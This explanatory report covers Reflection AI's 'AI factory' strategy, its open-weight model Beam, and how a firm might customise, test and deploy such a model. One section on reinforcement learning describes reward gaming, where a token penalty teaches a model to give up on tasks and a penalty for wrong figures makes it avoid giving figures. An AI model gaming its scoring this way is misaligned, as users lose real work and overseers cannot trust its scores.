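# Reflection AI's "AI factory" strategy for enterprises and governments

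## What is Reflection AI, and what does it mean by an "AI factory"?

Reflection AI is a New York company that makes large language models and publishes their weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Misha Laskin, now chief executive, and Ioannis Antonoglou, now president and chief technology officer, founded it in March 2024 after leaving Google DeepMind. Its investors include the chipmaker Nvidia. By July 2026, Reflection had about 230 employees, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. It released its first model, Beam, in October 2026.

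On its website, Reflection AI says its purpose is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and make it accessible to everyone. Beam is free for anyone to download, so the company needs another source of income. The main one it has in mind is the "AI factory", which is roughly the means for a company or government to build and run its own AI system. People in the industry use that phrase for at least three different things, and Reflection uses it for more than one of them in its own announcements.

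### From coding agents to open models

*The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* gives a detailed account of the founders' careers. It is a friendly source, since its author, Kosner, works for Sequoia Capital, which has backed Reflection since 2024. Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as its 25th employee and wrote the low-level code that made the neural networks of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, run fast enough to beat the champion Lee Sedol. Laskin, who had just finished a doctorate in physics, read the AlphaGo paper and changed fields. The two later worked together on Gemini, Google's large language model. Antonoglou led the team that trained it on human feedback, and Laskin led the work on reward models, which score a model's answers to guide its training.

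Both men had worked in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is adjusted towards the attempts that scored well. The score is easy to define in Go, where a player wins or loses, but most office work has no such clear score. In 2024 the founders bet that language models already had the breadth, and that a great deal of reinforcement learning would make them reliable enough to do whole jobs unattended.

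Reflection's early product, Asimov, was a software agent that answered engineers' questions about their own company's code. If asked how users log in, for example, it would write a description and cite the lines of code or chat messages that supported each point. Asimov ran inside the customer's own Amazon cloud account, according to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, and customers bought it by annual licence. So Reflection was selling AI that ran in customers' own cloud accounts well before it had a model of its own.

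According to Kosner, Reflection at that stage took base models that other laboratories had published and trained them further. By 2025 the best of those were Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), while Meta, long the main Western supplier, was turning towards closed models. Reflection could hardly offer a Chinese base model to a ministry or a regulated bank, so it decided to train one from scratch and raised $2 billion to do it in October 2025. Some of Kosner's account may be hindsight, since Kosner also writes that governments and regulated firms only later turned out to be the customers. The announcement at the time, as eeNews Europe reported it, focused more on open access to frontier AI and on extending the company's methods from coding to agents in general.

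Reflection took another year to produce its model, Beam, which it unveiled on 5 October 2026 and let a select group try through a waitlist. On 16 October it released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The release also included compressed versions that need less hardware, code templates for customising the model, and tools for measuring how customisation affects its abilities and safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*).

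### Renting a model and holding one

The best-known AI companies sell access to their models through a closed API, a connection to a service the company runs. A law firm that wants a contract summarised sends the text to the company's servers and gets a summary back. The company keeps the model's weights and can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service.

With an open-weight model, a firm downloads the weights and runs them on machines it owns or rents. Constantin (2026) defines the term this way in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*. Much of the press calls Beam "open source", which is a looser description. An open-weight model may not come with its training data. Without that data, outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it or check everything that went into it.

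Running a finished model to get answers is called inference, and it is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Nvidia's *The More You Buy, the More You Make*, a simple question takes one prompt and one set of tokens in reply, whereas an agent breaks a job into steps and produces a new set at each. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, found four providers offering Meta's open model Muse Spark Open at $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. At those rates, an agent that reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 10,000 costs about 29 cents per run, or about $290,000 a month for a company that runs it a million times. A company that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't pay these per-token fees, but it does pay for the chips, electricity and engineers.

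Post-training means training a finished base model further to fit it to particular work. Suppose a bank has ten thousand old loan files, each with a credit officer's memo. Training on those pairs adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that it writes memos more like the bank's. Deutscher's example is a start-up that uses the published templates to improve Beam's programming.

Reflection's strategy depends heavily on post-training, because Beam is not the most capable model available, or even the most capable open one. Reflection hopes that a decent open model trained on good private data will match a better closed model on the buyer's own tasks. Thomson Reuters goes further in a technical report, arguing that many kinds of institutions can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models, provided they do much more than light fine-tuning. If that is wrong, or true only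 of a few narrow tasks, most buyers would do better to pay for the closed model.

The same report defines sovereign AI, for an organisation, as the ability to build, deploy and govern its use of AI independently. The term is used more loosely for countries. In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a proposed expansion of Korea's "sovereign AI factory infrastructure" with the Korean internet company Naver and the investment firm Brookfield. It would run on Nvidia's American technology, so it could be called sovereign if what matters is that the machines are in Korea, but it is harder to call it independent. Laskin made a related point about Chinese models when he described open models to Kosner as Trojan horses for the infrastructure that comes with them. The same seems to apply to an American model that comes with Nvidia chips.

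### Three things called an AI factory

Nvidia has used the phrase "AI factory" for years to mean a data centre that turns electricity into tokens. It says older data centres were for storing files. At an industry conference in 2025, Wade Vinson, Nvidia's chief data centre engineer, argued that power will limit every future data centre, and therefore its revenue. On that argument, owners should care most about how many tokens they get per watt, a measure on which Nvidia says the chips it sells do best. Vinson had in mind sites with 100,000 or more processors, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA's Vision for AI Factories*.

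Nvidia also uses the term "AI factory" for much smaller installations. Nvidia's *How AI Factories Generate Revenue* includes the example of Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer that trains and customises models on a cluster on its own premises. The company processes over a billion tokens a week there, or about 1,650 a second.

The second use of the term refers to one project in South Korea. On 16 March 2026, Reflection and Shinsegae Group, a Korean retail conglomerate, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually binds neither side to build or pay. That day's press release, Reflection AI's *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026), describes the "AI factory" as a single 250-megawatt site that would run Reflection's models on Nvidia chips and serve Korean companies and public agencies. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with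 US tech firm* (2026) describes it as a data centre that would be the largest in the country.

On 4 October 2026, the day before Beam's unveiling, Olson (2026) reported in the Axios article *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up the AI race* that Reflection's ultimate goal is an "AI factory" with which institutions set up their own localised AI systems. A company would combine its private data with Reflection's models and secure its own computing power. The resulting system should be cheap to run and closely fitted to the company's work. Much of the article relies on unnamed sources, and Reflection's spokesperson declined to comment, so the details deserve some caution. The outline does fit what Reflection has let its investors publish, as Kosner writes that the company is building "AI factories and custom systems" to put its models into use.

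The Korean project differs from this product in who provides the computers, although Olson treats it as a first test of the product. In Olson's description, the buyer arranges them. In Korea, the two partners plan a joint venture to build one large site for other organisations to use. A Korean insurer that signed up could keep its own copy of Beam and its own post-trained version, but it would run them on someone else's machines, much as it would with any cloud provider. Lockheed Martin's in-house cluster is closer to the product described in Axios than the Shinsegae site is.

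An institution that runs its own cluster has to find and pay for the chips, power and staff, but no outside provider can switch it off. Renting avoids nearly all of that expense, but the provider can then cut off the institution's access.

### Who is meant to buy it

Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that Reflection presents Beam as a "workhorse" for enterprises, the public sector and developers. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, identify a narrower group of Western companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or aren't allowed to. Olson gives banks and the Pentagon as examples, and adds that hedge funds and trading firms are already keen to build private systems because they closely guard their data, which is their whole advantage.

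Laskin tells such buyers that using a closed model is like renting a flat, where the landlord can raise the rent, while using an open one is like owning a house, which they can alter at will. He argues that a large bank shouldn't rent what may become its most important piece of intellectual property.

Many American companies don't object to Chinese models and, as Marshall notes, already use them because they are cheap. To win those companies, Beam has to beat DeepSeek and Kimi on cost or quality. A defence ministry won't use Chinese models, so there Beam competes with other Western open models, including Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia's own Nemotron, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which came out one day before Beam's weights. This second market is smaller but looks much easier for a newcomer, and the AI factory suits it better.

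Reflection is targeting the part of the market where open models have sold worst so far. Olson reports that open-weight models have at times accounted for more than half of all use on platforms that offer many models. But most of the money is in corporate spending, and executives and analysts say open models get only a small share of that. Forlini sees large enterprises moving towards open models for data security and cost. That may well be right, but a move in that direction does not yet give Reflection the volume of business it needs.

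### Timeline

Reflection has tended to announce more than it has delivered. In January 2026, eight months before the company had a model to show, Antonoglou told Heath (2026), in *Inside Reflection*, that it hoped to release the world's most powerful open-weight model later that year. Beam arrived that year, but Reflection's own figures put Kimi K3 ahead of it. In April, Shinsegae and Reflection named six areas of retailing where they planned to apply AI, including ordering, pricing and customer management, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*. Five days after Beam's unveiling, Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of early talks.

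FutureSearch describes Reflection's deals with customers as memoranda that state no price. In the contracts that involve large sums, Reflection is the buyer of computing power. Of the items below, outsiders can use only Beam today.

| Date | Event | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Laskin and Antonoglou found Reflection | Done | Forlini |
| March 2025 | Public launch with $130 million, to build coding agents | Done | FutureSearch |
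| October 2025 | $2 billion raised; turn to open models | Done | Kosner |
| 16 March 2026 | Memorandum with Shinsegae for a 250-megawatt site | Signed, as a statement of intent | Reflection AI |
| April 2026 | Six areas of retailing named for joint work | Announced | The Asia Business Daily |
| May 2026 | Agreements to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War | Signed | Forlini |
| June–July 2026 | Computing deals with SpaceX ($6.3 billion) and the cloud provider Nebius ($1 billion) | Signed; SpaceX capacity in use from June | Forlini, FutureSearch |
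| 4 October 2026 | Axios describes the AI factory as a product | Reported, largely from unnamed sources | Olson |
| 5 October 2026 | Beam unveiled | Early access by waitlist | Constantin |
| 10 October 2026 | Nvidia in talks to invest more or buy the company | Reported, at an early stage | Reuters |
| 16 October 2026 | Beam's weights released; hosted version in free public beta | Running | Marshall |
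| End of 2026 | Date by which Shinsegae and Reflection agreed to form their joint venture | Planned | The Korea Times |

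## What would a customer get, and how would it build its own system?

In July 2026, Reflection described its offer on its website as four layers. The lowest is the open model, which is now Beam. The second is the "open core AI stack", which is open-source software in containers (bundles that run the same way on any machine), with recipes for customising the model and running agents. The third is the AI factory, which Reflection defines as the physical and operational infrastructure that runs the stack at production scale. The top layer, "solutions", connects the other three to a customer's work.

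On that page, "AI factory" means only the machinery and its upkeep, while Olson uses the term for the whole package. A customer signing a contract for "an AI factory" would benefit from asking which of the two it covers.

### Who provides the computers?

Olson reports that the customer secures its own computing power. The phrase "physical infrastructure" on Reflection's website suggests that Reflection supplies the machines. But on the same website, Reflection tells enterprises they can run its models on their own infrastructure or on that of Reflection's partners, and it offers public bodies deployment on "sovereign infrastructure". None of these statements commits Reflection to supplying its own machines.

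The deals with known terms mostly fit Olson's version. Under its agreement with the US Department of Energy, Reflection provides models that the department can customise for its data, and the work runs on the department's computers, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Asimov worked in much the same way, and Sacra notes that this moved much of the computing cost onto the customer. The Korean project is the exception. Shinsegae would provide the land and building, and Reflection would design and operate the equipment inside, according to Oladimeji's *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center* (2026).

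So a buyer would probably have to pay for computing separately, by buying servers or renting them from a cloud company, unless it becomes a tenant of a site like the Korean one. Reflection could sell a bundle that includes computing, since it rents a lot of computing power and already hosts a version of Beam. But in July its website listed no price or contract terms for one.

For customers who want the machines in their own building, Reflection's announced route is through the computer maker Dell, which has a separate product line called the Dell AI Factory. In a press release of 18 May 2026, Dell (2026) named Reflection among the companies behind its new offerings. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* says the two firms "are collaborating to bring" Reflection's models on-premises, meaning onto computers at the customer's own site. Tech Edition's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack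 for enterprise AI agents* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models already run on Dell's systems, while Reflection's are "coming".

In May, Reflection had no model of its own to install. Now that Beam's weights are public, a company can buy suitable servers from any vendor and install Beam without waiting for Dell. A finished Dell product would add a tested configuration and technical support.

| Part of the offer | Supplier | Price or terms | Status | Source |
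|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam's weights | Reflection | Free, Apache 2.0 licence | Released 16 October 2026 | Marshall |
| Training recipes and testing tools | Reflection and partners | Published alongside the weights | Released 16 October 2026 | Deutscher, EconoTimes |
| Beam as a hosted service | Reflection | Free during beta; later price undecided at launch | Running | Marshall |
| Beam hosted by others | Partners such as Baseten | Each partner sets its own price | Part of the October launch | Marshall |
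| Beam on Dell's systems | Dell and Reflection | Not in the May announcements' description of the partnership | Announced as "coming" | Tech Edition |
| AI factory and solutions | Reflection, partners and customer | No price or contract form on the website in July | No date given | Reflection's website |

The launch came with more than 40 partners and integrations, according to EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026). A customer could therefore assemble most of a system today without signing anything with Reflection, but fitting the model to its own business would take custom work.

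### Choosing the work and clearing the data

Suppose a trading firm employs 40 analysts who write about 400 confidential research notes a month. It has kept six years of them, nearly 29,000 in all. The firm wants an assistant that answers traders' questions from these notes and cites the note each answer came from. It also wants the assistant to write a first draft of the note an analyst writes whenever a company reports its results.

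Before working on a model, the firm has to decide what would count as success. To test how well the system answers questions, the firm's analysts could write 300 questions, each with the right answer and the note that contains it. Drafts are harder to grade. A program can check that every figure matches the company's published results, but only an analyst can judge whether the draft covers what matters. Reflection's engineers might help design these tests, but they can't know what this firm considers a good note.

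A trading firm also has to guard against hindsight in its tests. If it tests Beam on a note from 2023, the model's training data may have included what happened to that company afterwards, which would make its draft look more insightful than it is. Beam's weights came out on 16 October 2026, so only notes written after that date are certain to be new to the model. By early December the firm has a little over 600 of these, which it sets aside for testing.

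The firm then checks which notes it has permission to use. Some old notes quote bank research that the firm may read but may not use for training. Others discuss pending deals that only certain staff may know about. If 6,000 notes have to come out, about 22,000 remain. This is slow work for lawyers and compliance staff, and no supplier can do it for them. Partners sell tools for the mechanical part. Dell advertises faster indexing of billions of files. It also says that Palantir's data platform is coming to Dell's on-premises systems, where it would pull in records from around a company and map how they relate.

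### Looking things up

The cheapest way to give a model private knowledge is retrieval, which means finding documents relevant to a question and adding them to the model's prompt. Software first cuts the notes into passages. A small model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a trader asks about a shipping company's debts, the software also converts the question into a list, finds the passages with the closest lists and pastes them into Beam's prompt. Beam uses those passages to write its answer, without any change to its weights.

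The firm couldn't realistically skip the search and paste in every note. EconoTimes reports that Beam can process up to one million tokens at a time. If each note runs to 1,500 tokens, about 660 would fit, or 3% of the collection, and the firm would pay for the model to read all 660 each time someone asked a question.

Retrieval also protects confidential material better, because the search software can check who is asking and leave out notes that the trader isn't allowed to see. The firm can remove a note by deleting it from the index. Training offers no such control, because it blends all the notes into one set of weights, and anyone who can use the model might extract a fact that only a few people were cleared to know. The firm should therefore keep its secrets in the index and out of the training data as far as it can.

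Training is also a rather poor way to teach facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief, Mishaeli and Elisha, 2023) found that retrieval consistently did better than further training on the same texts, both for facts probably already in the models' training data and for new ones. The models tested were much smaller than Beam, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but it still makes sense to build retrieval first and see what still goes wrong.

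For retrieval, the customer supplies the documents, and a cloud or database company can supply the search software. Reflection supplies only the model that reads the results, and a closed model could do that too. If a customer needs only retrieval, the main reasons to choose Beam are to keep the documents away from a closed model's maker or to save money.

### Training on examples

Post-training is worth its cost when the model has the right information but still handles it badly. For example, the firm may find that Beam's drafts are accurate but leave the one surprising number until the fifth paragraph. It could first try putting clearer instructions and two or three example notes in the prompt, which costs almost nothing, and then post-train the model if that fails.

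The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples. The firm collects, say, 3,000 past cases, each pairing a company's results with the note an analyst wrote about them. The training software feeds Beam the results and has it predict the note one token at a time. Wherever Beam gives a low probability to the token the analyst wrote, the software adjusts the weights to raise that probability. After enough cases, Beam's drafts start to resemble the firm's notes.

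Beam's notes will resemble the bad notes too. If half the analysts lead with the surprise and half mention it only near the end, Beam will learn to do both, so training on 3,000 carefully chosen notes will probably work better than training on all 22,000.

Adjusting every weight in a model of Beam's size takes a lot of hardware. A common shortcut, called low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a table of weights measuring 8,000 by 8,000 holds 64 million numbers. The correction to it is the product of two smaller tables, one 8,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,000, which together hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The firm can store several such corrections, one for each kind of work, alongside a single copy of Beam. These corrections can't express as much as full training could, which seldom matters for style and format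 but may matter if the task is new to the model.

The published recipes are code for running jobs like these. Accounts differ on who wrote them. Deutscher describes them as Reflection's release, while EconoTimes reports that partners supplied the workflows for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A customer should find out before relying on a recipe, since it will want to know who fixes it when a library update breaks it. On 16 October Reflection also promised recipes for self-distillation within days. In self-distillation a model learns from its own output, typically by producing several answers and training on the better ones, which helps a customer that has plenty of tasks but few good examples.

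The customer supplies the examples and either supplies or rents the chips. It could also hand the training to another company. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Reflection's American rival Thinking Machines released its open model, Inkling, with customisation as the selling point, and customers can fine-tune it on the company's platform, Tinker. The customer then wouldn't have to run a training cluster, but the trading firm would have to send its notes to another company's computers.

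### Training by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not example answers. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds open-source software for running language models, describes the procedure as a loop. Copies of the model attempt tasks, each in an isolated environment that carries out the model's actions and produces a score. The training software then uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights, making actions from the better attempts more likely. It sends the new weights to the copies, and the process repeats.

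The firm's question-answering assistant suits this well. Its environment would be a copy of the search system. Beam could search several times, read the results and reply, and a program would check the answer and the cited note. Analysts would have to write many more questions than the 300 in the test, or have a model draft them from the notes and check a sample. Drafting research notes is much less suitable. The firm could score a draft by whether its recommendation made money, but a careless recommendation can make money by luck, so a model would need a vast number of attempts before its scores reflected skill.

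The scoring rule can have effects its designers didn't expect. Reflection penalised Beam for every unnecessary token, and Antonoglou told Marshall that a team that does this naively gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task". In an invented example, a solved task earns 1 point and the penalty deducts 0.02 points per thousand tokens, so an attempt that uses 30,000 tokens loses 0.6. If the model succeeds half the time, trying earns an average of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points. Giving up at once earns about zero, so training pushes the model towards giving up. Once the model succeeds nine times in ten and needs only 20,000 tokens, trying earns an average of 0.5 points, and the penalty discourages unnecessary tokens without making it better to give up.

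Antonoglou's solution was a very large amount of reinforcement learning. Over four weeks, Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Including evaluations and experiments, it used about 1.3 billion of the isolated environments, which ran on as many as 883,006 virtual CPUs at once on Amazon's and Google's clouds. A customer can't repeat that and doesn't need to, because Beam is already trained to act as an agent. But a customer that writes its own scoring rule can run into the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, if the trading firm deducts points for wrong figures, its assistant may learn to avoid giving figures.

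Reflection's numbers also allow a crude estimate of the chip time needed. If the whole cluster was busy throughout, each attempt took about four minutes of one chip's time. If the firm has 3,000 practice questions and lets Beam try each 16 times, the 48,000 attempts would take about 3,400 chip-hours, or a little over two days on 64 of the same chips. The firm would probably be less efficient than Reflection and would need more than one run to get the scoring right. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* explains that most of the time in such training goes on producing attempts, and that chips can sit idle while a few long attempts finish. This is a real problem, though Fireworks AI has an interest in it because it sells a service that produces attempts and trains on them at the same time.

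For most customers, the hardest part to get will be the environment and its scoring program, which only people who know the work can write. Helping customers write them may be the most useful service Reflection can sell. According to Sacra, Reflection sold Asimov through design partnerships, in which large engineering organisations used the product early, helped shape it and then served as references for later buyers. An early customer of the AI factory might get similar attention.

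### Testing and installing it

The firm now runs its 600 unseen notes through three systems, all with the same retrieval: the original Beam, the trained Beam, and the best closed model it is allowed to use. If some notes are too sensitive to send out, it can test the closed model on the rest. Leaving out the closed model would be the easiest way for a customer to fool itself, because training nearly always improves a model's score on the customer's own test.

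Small differences in scores could be due to chance. If a system passes 80% of 600 cases, the margin of error is about three points either way, so a score of 82% for a trained Beam against 80% for a closed model shows only that Beam is about as good.

Training a model on one job can make it worse at others, and can weaken its safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. Deutscher reports that the tools released with Beam measure both effects. Reflection trained Beam in its own command-line software, Mirror CLI. A model can learn behaviour that suits the tools it was trained with, so a customer that runs Beam in another agent program should test it there too.

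The firm must also pick a version of the weights. EconoTimes lists three formats, which store each weight in roughly 16, 8 or 4 bits. The smallest needs about a quarter of the memory of the largest and loses some quality. Training and compression can interact, so the firm should run its final tests on the exact version it will use.

A customer can install the system in three main ways. In a private cloud, the system runs in a section of a cloud company's data centre that only the customer can reach. The cloud company supplies and repairs the machines, and the customer's staff manage the software. If the system runs on the customer's premises, Dell or another maker supplies the servers, and the customer provides the space, power and technicians. A disconnected installation has no link to the outside. Staff carry in the weights, the containers and every later update on physical media, and Reflection's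 engineers cannot log in to help.

A disconnected system makes sense for a military network, but a trader's assistant is of little use without today's news and prices, so the invented firm would probably choose a private cloud or its own servers. A small hedge fund with no data centre would lean towards the cloud, at least until it knows how heavily its traders use the system.

Reflection's release covers a good part of the technical work at this stage. It includes settings for several popular serving engines, the programs that feed requests to a model and manage the chips' memory. It also includes a "drafter", a much smaller model that predicts the next few tokens. Beam can check several of these predictions in one step, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one, and it discards any that don't match its own. After the firm has trained Beam on its own notes, however, the drafter's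 predictions will match Beam's less often. This slows Beam down without making its answers worse, and the firm may have to train the drafter again.

Until recently, a buyer that wanted to run a model on its own premises had to use an open one. Tech Edition reports that Google's closed Gemini 3.0 is now available in preview on Dell servers, with technology that protects the data and the model during processing. A bank that only wants to keep its documents in the building may therefore have a stronger model to choose from. Beam still has an advantage with buyers that also want to change the weights.

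### Keeping it current

The assistant needs new notes every day, which the firm can add to the retrieval index. The trained part goes out of date more slowly. The firm might retrain it a few times a year, or when tests show that drafts are getting worse, and keep the old version ready in case the new one performs worse.

A new release of Beam is more disruptive. The firm's corrections work only with the old weights, so it would have to train and test again from the start. It can also keep running the version it has, which a customer of a closed service often can't do for long, but that version can fall behind when other models are improving quickly.

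### Can private data make up for a weaker model?

All this effort is worthwhile only if the customised model ends up close to the best closed ones, or is so much cheaper that a small gap doesn't matter. Beam starts some way behind them. It scores 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and that places it tenth among open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. Its weights have been public for only seven weeks, so the useful evidence comes from other models.

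One favourable example is similar to what the trading firm wants. In 2025 the start-up OpenPipe built ART·E, an assistant that answers questions by searching a person's email. It trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with just 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions that another model had written from the public archive of Enron's emails. The final training run cost roughly $80. On inboxes held back for testing, the trained model answered about 96% of questions correctly. OpenAI's o3, then among the strongest closed models, answered about 90% correctly with the same tools.

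OpenPipe sold training services, so it had reason to pick a task that would make them look effective. This task was very favourable because each question had a definite answer, a program could score the response, and the skill was narrow. The result suggests that a weaker model can beat a stronger one at searching a firm's own records, but it gives little reason to expect the same of open-ended judgement, such as deciding which of a company's numbers should worry an investor.

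Bloomberg's experience is less encouraging. In March 2023, Wu, Irsoy, Lu and colleagues presented *BloombergGPT*, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial documents, many from Bloomberg's own archives, and a similar amount of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues later compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On a test made up of linked questions about tables in financial reports, BloombergGPT had answered about 43% correctly. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly, with no financial training beyond whatever its general data contained.

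Few companies will ever have a better private archive than Bloomberg's, and it did not make up for the difference in general ability. Part of the reason is that working through a table depends more on reasoning than on financial knowledge, and stronger general models reason better. Finding the right email depends more on knowing how to search, which a small model can learn from practice. Before paying for any training, a customer can sort its own tasks by whether they depend more on general reasoning or on a skill that a small model can learn from practice.

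Unlike what Bloomberg did, post-training is cheap enough to repeat. If a much better open model appears next year, from Reflection or any other developer, the trading firm can train it within weeks using the cleared notes, practice questions and scoring programs it already has.

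## Is Beam good enough and cheap enough to build on?

A customer that has prepared its data and tests can train any open model on them, so it needs a reason to choose Beam. Reflection's main argument is cost. The company accepts that some open models are more capable, but claims that Beam does coding and agent work with much less computing. Independent tests put Beam well behind the best open models. The evidence of its efficiency is early and incomplete, and whether that efficiency saves a buyer money depends mostly on how busy the buyer's machines are.

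### What the specifications mean for a buyer

Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them, or about 4.6%, for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so the buyer has to keep all 501 billion parameters in memory, even though the chips only do the arithmetic for 23 billion per token. The total therefore determines how much hardware a buyer needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much work that hardware can do.

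Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens of text, which is plenty for broad general knowledge, but the total doesn't show how much of each kind of text was included. A Korean retailer would want to know how much was Korean, and the simplest way to find out is to test Beam in Korean.

Buyers may not be able to use Beam's full context window, the million tokens it can process at a time. SCRP (2026), a computing service for economists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, installed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model with the same advertised limit. A bug in vLLM, a popular serving engine, forced it to cap the window at 300,000 tokens. A buyer that needs very long prompts should test them on its own installation before paying for much hardware.

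Beam handles only text, so it can't read a scanned loan form, a chart in a research report or a photograph of a shop shelf, or operate a program by looking at the screen. The customer would have to convert images to text first or run a second model beside Beam. GLM-5.2 has the same limitation, and the LessWrong post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* lists it among the practical difficulties of using the model. This hardly matters for the trading firm's old notes, but an insurer that handles photographs of damaged cars would probably rule Beam out.

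Beam's Apache 2.0 licence is one of its clearer advantages over Muse Spark Open, its nearest American rival. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires products built on the model to display its name, Marshall reports. Any company with more than $20 million in revenue that sells access to the model also needs a separate agreement with Meta. A bank using the model internally could accept these terms, but a company of that size that wants to rent out a customised model would have to negotiate. Apache 2.0 has no such conditions, but neither does GLM-5.2's MIT licence, so Beam's advantage is only over Meta.

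### How capable is it?

Reflection chose GLM-5.2 as its main point of comparison, according to Constantin. That model was already available in June, and its maker, Z.ai, has since released GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 was about four months old when Reflection unveiled Beam, which is a long time in this field.

Reflection's own scores put Beam behind Kimi K3, even though companies usually publish scores that favour their models. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, much like the work Beam is meant for. Marshall compared the scores that Reflection and Meta published for this test and found that neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models. Deutscher is more favourable, reporting that Beam comes close to models four times its size on some benchmarks. A buyer should not rely too heavily on any of these results, since Artificial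 Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 among its legacy tests and uses version 4.0 instead.

FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 30 in October on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, while the best open-weight model at the time, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.

Both figures appear to come from an older version of the index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests with harder ones and moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability now each count for a quarter of the index. One of the new coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether the maintainer of a real open-source project would accept an agent's work on a task from that project. In Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent carries out scientific research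 tasks on a command line. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 very hard questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning.

The change hurt open models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's new model scored 55 on the older index, three points behind the leader. It scored 46 on the new one, 12 points behind.

| Model | Weights | Older index | Index from 27 October | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
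| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | 58 | Willison, Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 | 57 | Willison, Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 55 | 46 | Willison, Artificial Analysis |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 46 | – | FutureSearch |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | – | 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | – | 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| Beam | Open | 30 | – | FutureSearch |

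Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46 is on Artificial Analysis's new index and MiMo's 46 is on the old one, so the matching scores don't show that the two models are equal. On 27 October, before Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, no model with released weights scored above 32 on the new index, so MiMo lost at least 14 points if Artificial Analysis retested it. Beam would probably drop too, so its 30 on the old index doesn't put it nearly level with GLM-5.3, which scored 32 on the new one.

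Beam's competitors have also improved since it came out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to catch up with closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. So Beam isn't the leading choice even for a buyer that refuses Chinese models. Such a buyer should test Ergo and Muse Spark Open alongside it.

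Open models are further behind in some areas than in others. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and on FrontierCode 2.0 the best open model got 28% against the leader's 46%. These results are somewhat encouraging for Reflection, which built Beam for coding and agent work. The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 13% against the leader's 63% and most of the open models scored under 10%. A pharmaceutical company that wants an AI research scientist therefore has much less reason to start from an open model of Beam's class.

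Antonoglou answers that most work doesn't need the best model. He told Marshall that the models generating the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, are mid-sized "workhorse" models like Beam. That may be true, but the middle of the market is a difficult place to compete. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that GLM-5.2 was too expensive for bulk tasks and too weak for the hardest ones, so it had only a narrow niche unless users valued openness for its own sake. Beam is also weaker than the current leaders, so it has to be cheap to compete.

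### Where the efficiency comes from

Reflection claims that Beam needs three to four times less computing than comparable models. It estimates the computing behind each token from a model's active parameters. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so:

computing per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

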